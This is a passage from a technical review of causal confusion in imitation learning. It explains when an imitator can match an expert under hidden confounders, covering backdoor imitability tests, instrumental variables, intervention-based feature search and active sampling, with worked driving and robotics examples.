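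*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general form of this problem. Past variables can carry information about a hidden context, so the expert's recorded response to a given state and history may differ from how the expert would respond if someone had set that state from outside. A researcher who suspects ordinary covariate shift would keep the history and add data, while one who suspects a hidden confounder would look for inputs to remove. Removing inputs can make the learner perform worse, however, because smooth control often depends on past actions and some tasks are impossible without memory.

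### Recent robots and cars

A gap between validation error and driving performance doesn't show which diagnosis is right, and it may have other causes. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that training a driving policy longer on recorded drives, with no added inputs, produced the lowest prediction error among related versions but also the most at-fault failures. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes such gaps to causal confusion. But *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual error measures compare positions and miss jerky motion between them. Its method, which smooths the planned path without retraining the network, won a simulated driving competition. Validation error isn't always misleading. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a model that used only the car's own past motion had both the highest prediction error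 and the worst driving.

More direct evidence comes from changing one input at a time. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by cloning about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then swapped individual inputs between frames, which showed that the drone was repeating its last command and barely using the camera image or the goal. Swapping in another frame's last command changed the drone's new command by a median of 0.85 meters per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01.

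The causal diagnosis would suggest removing that input, but doing so didn't solve the problem, because the network began to copy the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger training raised the success rate to 21.1 percent, but further rounds and variants didn't improve it, and the policies still copied the last command on expert frames. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

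A policy can also fail by using its past actions too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict a robot's next action from its previous one. Older policies that output a single best action were more predictable than the human experts, as one would expect if they were copying past actions. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random samples, were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the experts by this measure. Hiding the past from these policies would have been the wrong remedy, because they already used it too little. Torne and colleagues instead trained them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, which brought their predictability close to the experts' and raised success rates.

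Several recent results support Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on data. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied history length and the number of demonstrations. On the "square" task, long histories reduced success with 50 demonstrations, but with 200 the drop was not statistically significant. For one architecture with 50 demonstrations, longer histories lowered the training loss, the validation loss and the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as overfitting followed by covariate shift, though each result comes from a single training run.

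*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested real robots on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without reopening the ones already checked. Policies that saw only the present succeeded 14.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.8 percent for policies that saw the full history. History helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. The paper attributes the failures to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain only a few of them.

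They also ran a simulated task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password, and trained the network to report how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which is what it needs to remember. The extra training made the reports more accurate on new expert runs. But on the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and task success fell from 56 to 19 percent. The network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in expert histories. In another experiment, on a mug-swapping task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that as they added demonstrations, performance with full histories fell at first but eventually matched their own method, which shows the policy only a few key past moments.

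More data may not always be enough. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a simulator that generates new demonstrations as fast as a network can train on them. Even then, adding history lowered the prediction error but sometimes also lowered the success rate. They list causal confusion and distribution shift as possible explanations without deciding between them. Their scripted demonstrator follows a randomly drawn plan, with its own waypoints, speed and grasp angle. The current state doesn't fully reveal this plan, so the learner can only partly observe the reasons for the actions it imitates.

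## When can an imitator match an expert who sees more than it does?

Park and Levine's demonstrator followed a plan its imitator couldn't see. Such gaps are common because a camera or log rarely captures everything a person responded to. Zhang and colleagues worked out when an imitator can still perform as well as the expert, and when even unlimited demonstrations are not enough.

The main example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. The drone records a driver's acceleration (X), along with the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the car in front (Z). The driver also responds to the front car's tail light (L), which the drone can't see from above. The driver's reward (Y) depends on X, Z and L, and nobody records it.

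To show how badly cloning can fail here, Zhang and colleagues let each variable be only 0 or 1. ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Z and a hidden bit U are independent fair coin tosses, and the other variables are L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ not-L, and Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L.

| Z | U | L | X (driver) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
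| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver earns 1 every time. But the drone records only Z and X, and for either value of Z the driver chooses X = 1 half the time. A perfect clone of P(x | z) therefore chooses X at random, with equal probability. Substituting Z ⊕ U for L in the formula for Y cancels the two Zs and leaves Y = X ⊕ U, so the clone earns 1 only when its action differs from U. Since Z carries no information about U, the clone earns 0.5 on average, and so does every other policy that uses only Z. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the clone already matches the recorded behavior exactly.

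### The backdoor test

The notation do(π) means that a policy π chooses the action in the expert's place. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy π for which P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model compatible with the causal graph. The policy has to work in all of these models because the imitator can't tell which one it is in.

Their Theorem 1 covers the easy case, in which the imitator sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden confounder affects that action. The imitator can then match the expert's reward by copying the expert's response to those causes. Ordinary behavioral cloning is valid in this case, given enough data.

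Theorem 2 covers the case where the imitator and the expert have different inputs. A set of the imitator's inputs is called *π-backdoor admissible* if it blocks every path between X and Y that remains once the arrows leaving X are deleted. The expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The imitator should then copy P(x | z) for the inputs z in that set and ignore its other inputs.

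The deleted arrows carry the effect of the action. Any other open path means that the expert's choice was related to something else that affects the reward. Once the set blocks those paths, the remaining variation in the expert's choices is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, so the imitator can choose at random with the same probabilities as the expert, given the variables in the set.

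The highway graph fails this test because the path X ← L → Y passes through the tail light, which the imitator can't observe. If we remove the arrow from L to Y, so that the light influences the driver but not the reward, the graph passes because Z blocks both remaining paths, X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y.

In the passing case, suppose the gap to the front car is short half the time. The tail light is on in 80 percent of short-gap cases and 10 percent of long-gap cases, and the driver brakes exactly when it is on. The reward is 1 for braking at a short gap or not braking at a long one, and 0 otherwise. The driver earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 on average. A clone that sees only the gap brakes at random, with probability 0.8 when the gap is short and 0.1 when it is long. It also averages 0.85, although it often brakes at different moments than the driver.

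To prove that the test is necessary, Zhang and colleagues show that for any graph that fails it, they can build a model much like the highway example, in which the expert always earns the reward and the imitator earns it half the time. This is a worst case, so failing the test means only that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert. An imitator may still do well in the environment it faces.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, show that it is enough to check one set of inputs, consisting of the available inputs that directly or indirectly cause the action or the reward. If that set fails, so does every other. The set to check leaves out inputs that are only effects, such as the dashboard brake light.

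Leaving out such inputs can bring the imitator's rewards much closer to the expert's. Zhang and colleagues adapted real highway trajectories to a graph in which the imitator sees the front car's speed and whether a car on the left is braking. The front car's tail light and the weather both influence whether the left car brakes, and the weather also affects the reward. The left car's braking is therefore a collider, and using it as an input opens a path between the driver's action and the reward. The total absolute difference between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the imitator used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 when it also used the left car's braking.

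### Matching a reward without knowing it

In the braking example, the clone learned its policy entirely from the recorded gaps and actions. If the reward had been for the opposite behavior, the driver and the clone would both have earned 0.15. An imitator can therefore match an expert's reward without learning what the reward is or whether the expert performs well. The clone also can't tell that always braking at short gaps and never at long ones would have earned 1. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an extension in which partial knowledge of the reward's form lets the imitator outperform the expert.

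Imitability therefore doesn't imply identifiability, or the reverse, and Zhang and colleagues give an example of each case. In the first, the expert's action X affects a recorded variable W, which affects an unrecorded reward Y, with no confounders. An imitator that copies the frequencies of X also reproduces those of W, and therefore those of Y. But the recorded data are consistent with an average reward of either 0.1 or 0.9, so the reward is imitable but not identifiable.

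For the opposite case, imagine a nurse who treats two equally common types of patient, A and B. The nurse can tell the types apart and presses the matching button (X). A pump then delivers drug A or B (W), but 10 percent of the time it delivers the wrong one. The patient recovers (Y) if the drug matches their type. The records list the button, the drug and the outcome, but not the type.

The nurse cures 90 percent of patients, while an imitator who can't see the type cures 50 percent whatever it does. We can calculate that 50 percent from the records. Among patients for whom the nurse pressed A, those who got drug A recovered and those who got drug B by mistake didn't. The reverse holds for button B. Each drug would therefore cure half of all patients if everyone got it. This reasoning is called *front-door adjustment*, and it assumes that the pump's mistakes are unrelated to the patient's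 type. (Zhang and colleagues' version has no mistakes, so it lacks the overlap that the adjustment needs.) The effect of each button is therefore identifiable even though the nurse's performance is not imitable.

Imitation still requires some knowledge about the reward. The highway graph passes or fails depending on whether the tail light affects the reward, so an engineer has to know which hidden variables don't affect the reward.

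### Using the recorded frequencies

Theorem 2 uses only the graph. Sometimes the recorded frequencies let an imitator match the expert even though the graph fails the test. Zhang and colleagues call this *practical imitability*. Suppose that 90 percent of the nurse's patients are type A, that the nurse reads the type correctly 90 percent of the time, and that the pump is as reliable as before. A patient recovers if the nurse and the pump are both right or both wrong, so the nurse cures 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of patients. Pressing A for everyone also cures 82 percent, and the imitator can calculate this from the records using front-door adjustment.

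If the nurse reads the type correctly only 70 percent of the time, the nurse's cure rate falls to 66 percent. Pressing A for everyone would cure 82 percent of patients, and pressing B for everyone would cure 18 percent, so the imitator can match the nurse by pressing A for a random 75 percent of patients and B for the rest (0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66). Pressing A for everyone would do better, but the imitator couldn't tell that without a record of the reward.

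When the reward isn't recorded, the method needs a *surrogate*, a recorded variable through which the action has all of its effect on the reward. If the true reward is the patient's quality of life a year later, and the treatment and the patient's type affect it only through recovery, then matching the recovery rate also matches the reward. When the two types are equally common, the method fails because neither button cures more than half of the patients, so no mixture of the two can reach the nurse's 90 percent.

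Knowing that an arrow matters only in some circumstances can also help. In Jamshidi and colleagues' example, an imitator doesn't know the speed limit, but in heavy traffic the expert driver's speed doesn't depend on it. They prove that the graph for each circumstance must pass the backdoor test separately. If the limit influenced the driver only in light traffic and the reward only in heavy traffic, both graphs would pass, and the imitator could copy the driver's speeds for each traffic level. But deciding whether imitation is possible is NP-hard in general with this kind of knowledge, whereas without it a single check for blocked paths is enough.

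### Several actions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to tasks with more than one action. They show that an existing backdoor criterion for sequences of actions isn't sufficient here, using an example with two hidden fair bits, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first action equals U₁. The expert then sees a reading Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and copies it as the second action. The reward is 1 if the XOR of the two actions equals U₂. The expert always succeeds, because U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ = U₂. An imitator that doesn't know U₁ learns nothing about U₂ from the reading, so its expected reward can't exceed 0.5. The older criterion still accepts this graph.

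To check their *sequential π-backdoor* condition, Kumor and colleagues start with the last action and work backward. After choosing the inputs for that action, they redraw the graph with the imitator's policy in place of the expert's, then test the action before it. Each action must either pass the backdoor test in the redrawn graph or no longer affect the reward. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the imitator to match the expert, and give an efficient algorithm for checking it.

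Under the second option, a later action can correct an earlier one. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two exits is open, moves into the lane for that exit, and later takes the exit her lane leads to. A road sign also shows which exit is open, but she doesn't look at it. An imitator without a radio has to pick a lane at random. If it then copies her rule and takes the exit its lane leads to, it takes the open exit half the time. If it instead uses the sign to choose its exit, copying the relation between the sign and her choice, and can still change lanes, it always takes the open one.

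Here the imitator should use the sign, even though the sign is only correlated with the driver's action and her lane is the cause. De Haan and colleagues' method searches for the causes of the expert's action, so it would select the wrong input. Their method fits cases where the imitator sees everything the expert responds to. When the imitator sees less, it needs inputs that block the right paths in the causal graph, and these may differ from the inputs the expert uses.

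Kumor and colleagues sampled 10,000 random models for a graph in which a later action can repair an earlier one. With their method, the average gap between the imitator's and the expert's reward was 0.04 percent, compared with 0.26 percent when the imitator used every available input and 0.27 percent when it used the expert's inputs that it could see. All three gaps are small, presumably because random models rarely resemble the worst cases in the proofs.

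### Noise that carries over

*Instrumental variables* can be used to correct for some hidden confounders without a full causal graph. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so higher prices may appear to increase sales in the records. Fuel costs, the instrument in this example, also change prices, but they affect sales only through the price. An analyst can therefore use the price changes caused by fuel costs to estimate the effect of price on sales.

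Gokul Swamy and colleagues applied this method to imitation learning in 2022, for cases where noise in the expert's actions is correlated over time. Suppose that a driver starts 1 meter to the right (+1) or left (−1) of the lane's center and at each step steers back by half of the current offset. A crosswind that nobody records adds 1 meter to the right or left to the car's movement in both of the first two steps. The imitator tries to learn the driver's steering from the second step:

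| Offset at step 1 | Wind | Offset at step 2 | Recorded movement at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

The best-fitting line through the last two columns has a slope of +0.3, because the wind that pushed the car off center is still pushing it. A clone with this slope would steer away from the center, and its offset would grow by 30 percent at every step.

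The offset at step 1 can serve as an instrument. When it is +1 rather than −1, the average offset at step 2 is 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the average movement is −0.25 instead of 0.25. Dividing the difference in movement (−0.5) by the difference in offset (1) gives −0.5, the driver's true response.

This works because the wind adds to the movement and is unrelated to the starting offset. If the same wind had been blowing before step 1, it would have influenced that offset, and the instrument would be invalid. Shao's framework separates hidden variables that the expert can see from noise that the expert can't. To recover the expert's policy, it assumes the noise is additive and its influence lasts for a limited number of steps. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, developed a test for finding a valid instrument when a confounder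 affects actions over several steps. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that such methods need less knowledge of the graph than the backdoor test does, but make stronger assumptions about the noise.

### A test in simulated mazes

Tagor and colleagues tested the backdoor approach on much longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in gusty wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. The compass is a collider because it depends on both the robot's orientation, which influences the expert's actions, and the wind, which influences the reward. In the other task, a humanoid robot walks through a maze during earth tremors, and the imitator gets vibration sensor readings instead of the robot's true velocity.

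Running the sequential test on a task with 2,000 steps took more than four hours. Tagor and colleagues therefore assume that causal influences, including hidden ones, reach back only a few steps and that the same graph repeats throughout the task. They prove that testing a short window is then enough. The shorter test takes seconds and, for these tasks, leaves out the compass and the vibration sensor.

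They trained four imitation methods with and without the suspect sensor, then tested them after changing the wind or tremors. Besides behavioral cloning, the methods included SQIL and IQ-Learn, which also practice in the environment and learn how valuable each action is over the long run. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning, no sensor | SQIL, no sensor | IQ-Learn, no sensor | Best method with sensor |
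|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The fourth method, GAIL, trains the imitator to act in ways that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's behavior. Without the compass, it reached the goal in 74.1 percent of runs in the medium maze but only 7.3 percent in the large one. The versions with and without the sensor had earned similar rewards during training, when they faced the same wind or tremors as the expert.

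Full imitability fails in the four-legged task because the hidden orientation affects both the expert's movements and where those movements take the robot. Tagor and colleagues trained imitators anyway, using the inputs the test selects. The imitators performed close to the expert in the four-legged mazes but well below it in the medium humanoid maze. When full imitability fails, the graph alone is not enough to predict how far an imitator will fall short.

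Removing the sensor hurts performance when the confounding is weak. With the compass's wind error reduced to 15 percent of its normal strength, GAIL reached the goal of the medium maze in 80.5 percent of runs with the compass and 76.6 percent without it. But at 50 percent strength, SQIL and IQ-Learn never reached the goal when they used the compass.

The experiments also bear on the dispute over covariate shift. Even with the right inputs, cloning fell from 89 percent of the expert's success rate in the four-legged robot's medium maze to 71 percent in its large one, because errors compounded over the longer route. One of Spencer and colleagues' remedies, reweighting the demonstrations, didn't help with the imperfect pedestrian detector, and Tagor and colleagues prove that it can fail even with only one decision. In their example, a traveler chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds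 75 percent of the time, and an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather. It is windy 25 percent of the time, so the routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever one it is facing, and a wind-deflected compass predicts that choice.

| Policy | Success when windy 25% of the time | Success when windy 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
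| Clone that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

The demonstrations contain every combination of inputs and actions, so poor coverage isn't the cause. Following the compass is the best single prediction of the expert's choice for every combination of inputs, so no reweighting of those combinations changes the prediction.

The maze results show that having the right graph helps, but they don't test whether anyone could find it. Tagor and colleagues built the confounders and misleading sensors into the simulator, so they knew which input to remove.

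### Where does the graph come from?

Engineers who train a robot on recordings of real people usually don't have such a graph. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that a single missing arrow can make their method choose the wrong inputs. Kumor and colleagues reply that drawing conclusions in an environment with hidden variables requires some extra knowledge, which fits the causal hierarchy theorem.

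The recordings may not reveal a mistake in the causal diagram. In the braking example, suppose the tail light also affects the reward, so that braking is rewarded exactly when the light is on. The driver now earns 1. The recorded gaps and actions are unchanged, and so is the clone, but it now earns only 0.75 because its braking agrees with the light 68 percent of the time at short gaps and 82 percent at long gaps. An engineer who left out the arrow from the light to the reward would expect the clone to match the driver. No amount of drone footage would correct this error, because the footage shows neither the light nor the reward.

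Wrongly adding an arrow to the graph is safer than wrongly leaving one out. An extra arrow can open paths between the action and the reward but can never block one, so a set of inputs that passes the test in a graph with too many arrows also passes in the true graph. A cautious engineer should therefore draw every arrow and hidden confounder that they can't rule out. They don't need to know how strong any effect is, or to know about arrows that don't affect the relevant paths. But a graph with enough arrows will fail the test for every set of inputs, even when an imitator could match the expert. The engineer then needs experiments or knowledge of how the system works to rule arrows out.

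## Which interventions reveal what the expert's actions depend on?

An engineer who can't draw the causal graph from prior knowledge can experiment instead. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ possible lists of causes, so training and testing a separate network for each soon becomes impractical. De Haan and colleagues train one network that covers every list, then use interventions to search for the right one.

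### One network for every subset

A string *G* of *n* zeros and ones represents a candidate list of causes, with a 1 for each feature on the list. The network receives *G* and the observation, with every feature not on the list set to zero. Without *G*, it couldn't tell a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero. For each training example, the program draws *G* uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ strings and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. The result is a *graph-parameterized policy*, a single network that follows a different policy for each *G*.

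Suppose the driver from the brake-light example also brakes for red traffic signals. The recording of 1,000 frames now contains five pedestrians and five red signals, each in view for 20 frames and never two at once. The light still lags the brake by one frame. Assume the network learns the most accurate rule for each subset of the three features. On the road, a car meets ten such hazards and scores a point for each one if it stops and then drives on.

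| Features used | Errors on the recording | Points on the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 5 |
| Signal | 10% | 5 |
| Light | 2% | 0 |
| Pedestrian, signal | 0% | 10 |
| Pedestrian, light | 1.5% | 0 |
| Signal, light | 1.5% | 0 |
| All three | 0% | 10 |

The car that uses the pedestrian and the light stops for its first pedestrian and never moves again. The light is still on after the pedestrian has gone. In 95 of the 105 recorded frames with the light on and no pedestrian, the driver was waiting at a red signal, so the car keeps braking.

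### Running policies or asking the expert

In *policy execution* mode, the search picks a subset of features, runs the policy with that subset for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear formula in which each included feature adds a fixed weight to the predicted reward, and it tries subsets with high predicted reward more often. Finally, it keeps the features with positive weights.

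If the search has tried all eight subsets equally often, each weight is the average score with the feature minus the average without it. The pedestrian and the signal each get 6.25 − 1.25 = 5, and the light gets 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and the signal. Using all three features would score just as well, but the light's weight is negative because adding it lowers the scores of the smaller subsets.

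The linear formula makes large problems manageable. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, but only 50 weights and a constant to estimate. But the formula can lead the search to the wrong subset when features overlap. Suppose one camera alone scores 10, a second camera alone scores 9, both together score 8, and using no camera scores 0. If the fit counts all four cases equally, the cameras get weights of 4.5 and 3.5. Both weights are positive, so the search would keep both cameras even though the first does better alone.

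Policy execution requires a reward, and it finds the inputs that help a policy earn that reward, which may not be the ones the expert responds to. If the driver also slows down to read billboards, a search that rewards fast trips would drop billboards from the list of inputs.

*Expert queries* address the expert's behavior more directly. The program runs a mixture of the subset policies to collect states, finds the states where those policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. In the example, the eight policies split four to four on whether to brake when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. They also split four to four when the signal is red and the light is off. The expert would brake in both states, which matches only the policy that uses the pedestrian and the signal and the policy that uses all three features.

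No further query can separate those two, because they brake in exactly the same frames. But the search again fits a linear formula, this time to the policies' errors on the queried states. Suppose the search also queries the expert about an empty road with the light on, where the expert wouldn't brake. Subsets that include the light then average 1.75 wrong answers out of three, compared with 1 for subsets without it, so the search drops the light.

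### Results on the benchmarks

De Haan and colleagues tested both modes on the tasks to which they had added the expert's previous action. After tens of episodes of policy execution, rewards in MountainCar and Hopper approached those of policies trained without the previous action, and the search selected the true causes. GAIL, the adversarial method from the maze tests, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to do as well. Its training curves looked much the same with and without the previous action, so causal confusion does not explain why it needed so many episodes.

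Expert queries also identified the true causes in both tasks, although the final rewards were lower than with policy execution, and on Hopper lower than GAIL's. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label the states the learner visits and retrains on the answers, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. DAgger has to learn the right action wherever the learner goes, while the subset search only has to choose among policies it has already trained. Spencer and colleagues point out that methods like DAgger provably close the gap between validation error and performance. The search has no such proof, and it can't fix a policy that lacks the data to learn the right action.

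For the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image with a β-VAE, a network trained to represent an image as a few numbers that each track a separate aspect of the scene. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The policy found through policy execution then performed as well as the one trained without the added symbol in both Pong and UpNDown, and better than the confused policy in Enduro. In Pong, the features the method kept encoded the ball and paddles, and those it dropped encoded the symbol.

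Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. For instance, a Pong policy could agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball in the few frames that decide the point.

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) had less success when they rebuilt the method for 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. They scored policies on a scale where random play gets 0 percent and a human gets 100. Without the search stage, the method had a median score of 36.2 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for plain cloning. Adding 100 episodes of policy execution on six of the games improved performance only slightly. They suspect that the β-VAE failed to separate the aspects of the images.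 Their own method, which hides randomly chosen objects during training and uses no interventions, had a median of 51.2 percent.

### How many experiments are enough?

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) ask how many experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among N variables. Each experiment randomizes some of the variables and observes the rest. Randomizing a variable shows what it influences but hides what influences it, because the intervention cuts its incoming arrows. An experiment that randomizes two variables together therefore gives no information about an arrow between them.

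If the researcher can randomize only one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is greater than two, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If the researcher can randomize any number of variables at once, log₂N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. With a limit of *k* variables per experiment, where *k* is less than half of N, the number is (N/*k* − 1) + (N/(2*k*))log₂*k*. For 16 variables, these formulas give 15 experiments with one variable at a time, 7 with up to four at a time, and 5 with no limit.

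The logarithm comes from labeling the variables in binary. With eight variables, the labels run from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, at least one experiment randomizes one variable and not the other. But all three experiments randomize variable 111, which hides its causes, so the researcher adds a fourth round of observation alone to find them.

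These counts assume no hidden common causes, no selection and no feedback loops. They also assume that the independences in each experiment match the graph exactly and that the researcher knows them without error, so they don't include the number of trials each experiment needs. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that with hidden common causes, N single-variable experiments or 2log₂N multi-variable ones would be enough.

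Finding the causes of one action is much easier, because the arrows among the other variables don't matter. An engineer can randomize all *n* features independently in a single experiment and observe the expert's action. Under faithfulness, the features that still correlate with the action are its direct causes. The proof of de Haan and colleagues' Proposition 1 uses this argument.

That single experiment may still take many trials. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) studies how many questions it takes to learn a yes-or-no function of *n* yes-or-no features when only *d* of them matter. With randomized questions that depend on earlier answers, the number is on the order of *d* log *n* + 2ᵈ. If three of 1,000 features matter, that is roughly 30 + 8 questions, up to a constant factor.

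The logarithm comes from a binary search. If an expert brakes in one state but not in another, and the states differ in 16 features, the engineer can change half of those features and ask again. Whatever the answer, the engineer then has two states that differ in only 8 features and get different responses from the expert. Three more questions narrow the difference to a single cause. Once all *d* causes are known, 2ᵈ questions cover every combination of their values.

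*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, reports that with random examples alone, the fastest known method takes time that grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of *d*. Choosing the questions reduces this to time polynomial in *n* and 2ᵈ.

Such theorems assume that the engineer can ask about any combination of features and that the expert answers consistently. A driving simulator can show a pedestrian with the brake light off, but it may be unable to show a moving car with a speed of zero. De Haan and colleagues ask only about states that some policy has reached, so they have fewer questions to choose from.

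### Choosing where the expert starts

Some engineers cannot question the expert during a task or measure reward, but they can choose the state in which each demonstration begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) uses this choice to decide which features to hide from the imitator.

Suppose half the recordings in a set start in traffic, with a slow car and a lit brake light, and the other half start on an open road, with a fast car and no light. The light then predicts the car's speed, which influences what the driver does next. If the engineer instead sets each starting speed by a coin toss, slow and fast cars are equally likely to have the light on, so the light no longer predicts speed.

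The method draws starting states from a distribution that covers every possible state and records what the expert does from each one. For each observed feature, it looks for a variable in the starting state that is statistically dependent on both the feature and one of the expert's next few actions. If it finds none, it hides the feature.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost surely never hides a true cause. The guarantee requires that the causal graph stays the same over time, the expert uses only features that reflect the underlying state and reacts within a known number of steps, and the probabilities change smoothly. They also prove that with a randomized start, the procedure still hides every nuisance feature it would have hidden without one. In cases like the brake light, it also hides a nuisance feature that it would have kept if given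 ordinary recordings.

The procedure is conservative, so it can leave nuisance features in place. For example, a driver might judge speed by looking at the road and ignore the speedometer. The starting speed affects both the speedometer and the driver's actions, so the speedometer passes the test and the imitator still sees it. The method can remove features that record earlier actions, but not features that duplicate information the expert uses.

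In simulations, the researchers added a colored marker that showed the expert's previous action. On CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the method performed almost as well as a policy for which a person had covered the marker. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, it did much better than plain cloning but worse than the version with the marker covered, probably because the β-VAE hadn't fully separated the features. To allow for such imperfections, the program ignores very weak dependences. It could therefore hide a true cause with a weak enough effect, despite the theorem.

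*GABRIL* (2025) uses another source of evidence, human gaze, to guide the imitator's attention without interventions. But a driver may look at something without responding to it.

### Resampling a fixed dataset

Active sampling changes how often a learner sees each recorded example, so it requires no new contact with the expert or the environment. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained several value networks on the same recordings and sampled an example more often when the networks' estimates of how good an action was differed. They also tried sampling by the size of the learner's prediction error. With either method, the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which examples break the spurious correlation.

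One test used a simple traffic game in which a yellow tile lights up when the vehicle in front is stopped. Following the tile gives the right action for 98 percent of the data. With uniform sampling, a learner that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps to reach a good solution as one that couldn't. With active sampling, it learned about as fast as if the tile weren't there.

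Gupta and colleagues also used a maze dataset with 6,000 episodes in which the goal was at the top right and 200 in which it was placed at random. Active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the steps, but the final rewards were similar. They also chose the car-racing game Enduro because it was one of only a few, out of the 20 Atari games they checked, that consistently showed causal confusion. With the previous action drawn on the screen, active sampling raised the highest reward in Enduro by about 40 percent. Active sampling on 70 percent of the Enduro data also beat uniform sampling on all of it.

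Active sampling, like oversampling in the coin game, can't supply combinations missing from the data. If the maze data had no random-goal episodes, the networks could all treat the top right corner as the goal. In noisy data, sampling by prediction error may also keep selecting examples that nobody could predict.

### Having the right variables

All the methods that select features assume that each feature consistently represents one thing, so that keeping or dropping it has a clear meaning. This is far from guaranteed for camera images. A single pixel may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next, and a number inside a neural network may respond to both the ball and the score.

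In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the features don't need to be disentangled. They applied de Haan and colleagues' policy execution search directly to the image features of a modern robot policy. In simulation, two robot arms learned to pass a red cube from one to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. When the researchers removed those six cubes, the original policy's success rate fell from 89 to 23 percent, while their version succeeded 82 percent of the time.

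Part of this gain may not come from finding causes. A randomly chosen subset of features, with no search, succeeded 48 percent of the time. Each image has 153,600 features, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of the subsets. Because training includes each feature with probability one half, nearly every subset the network is trained on contains about half of them. That may explain why using all the features reduced success to 2 percent.

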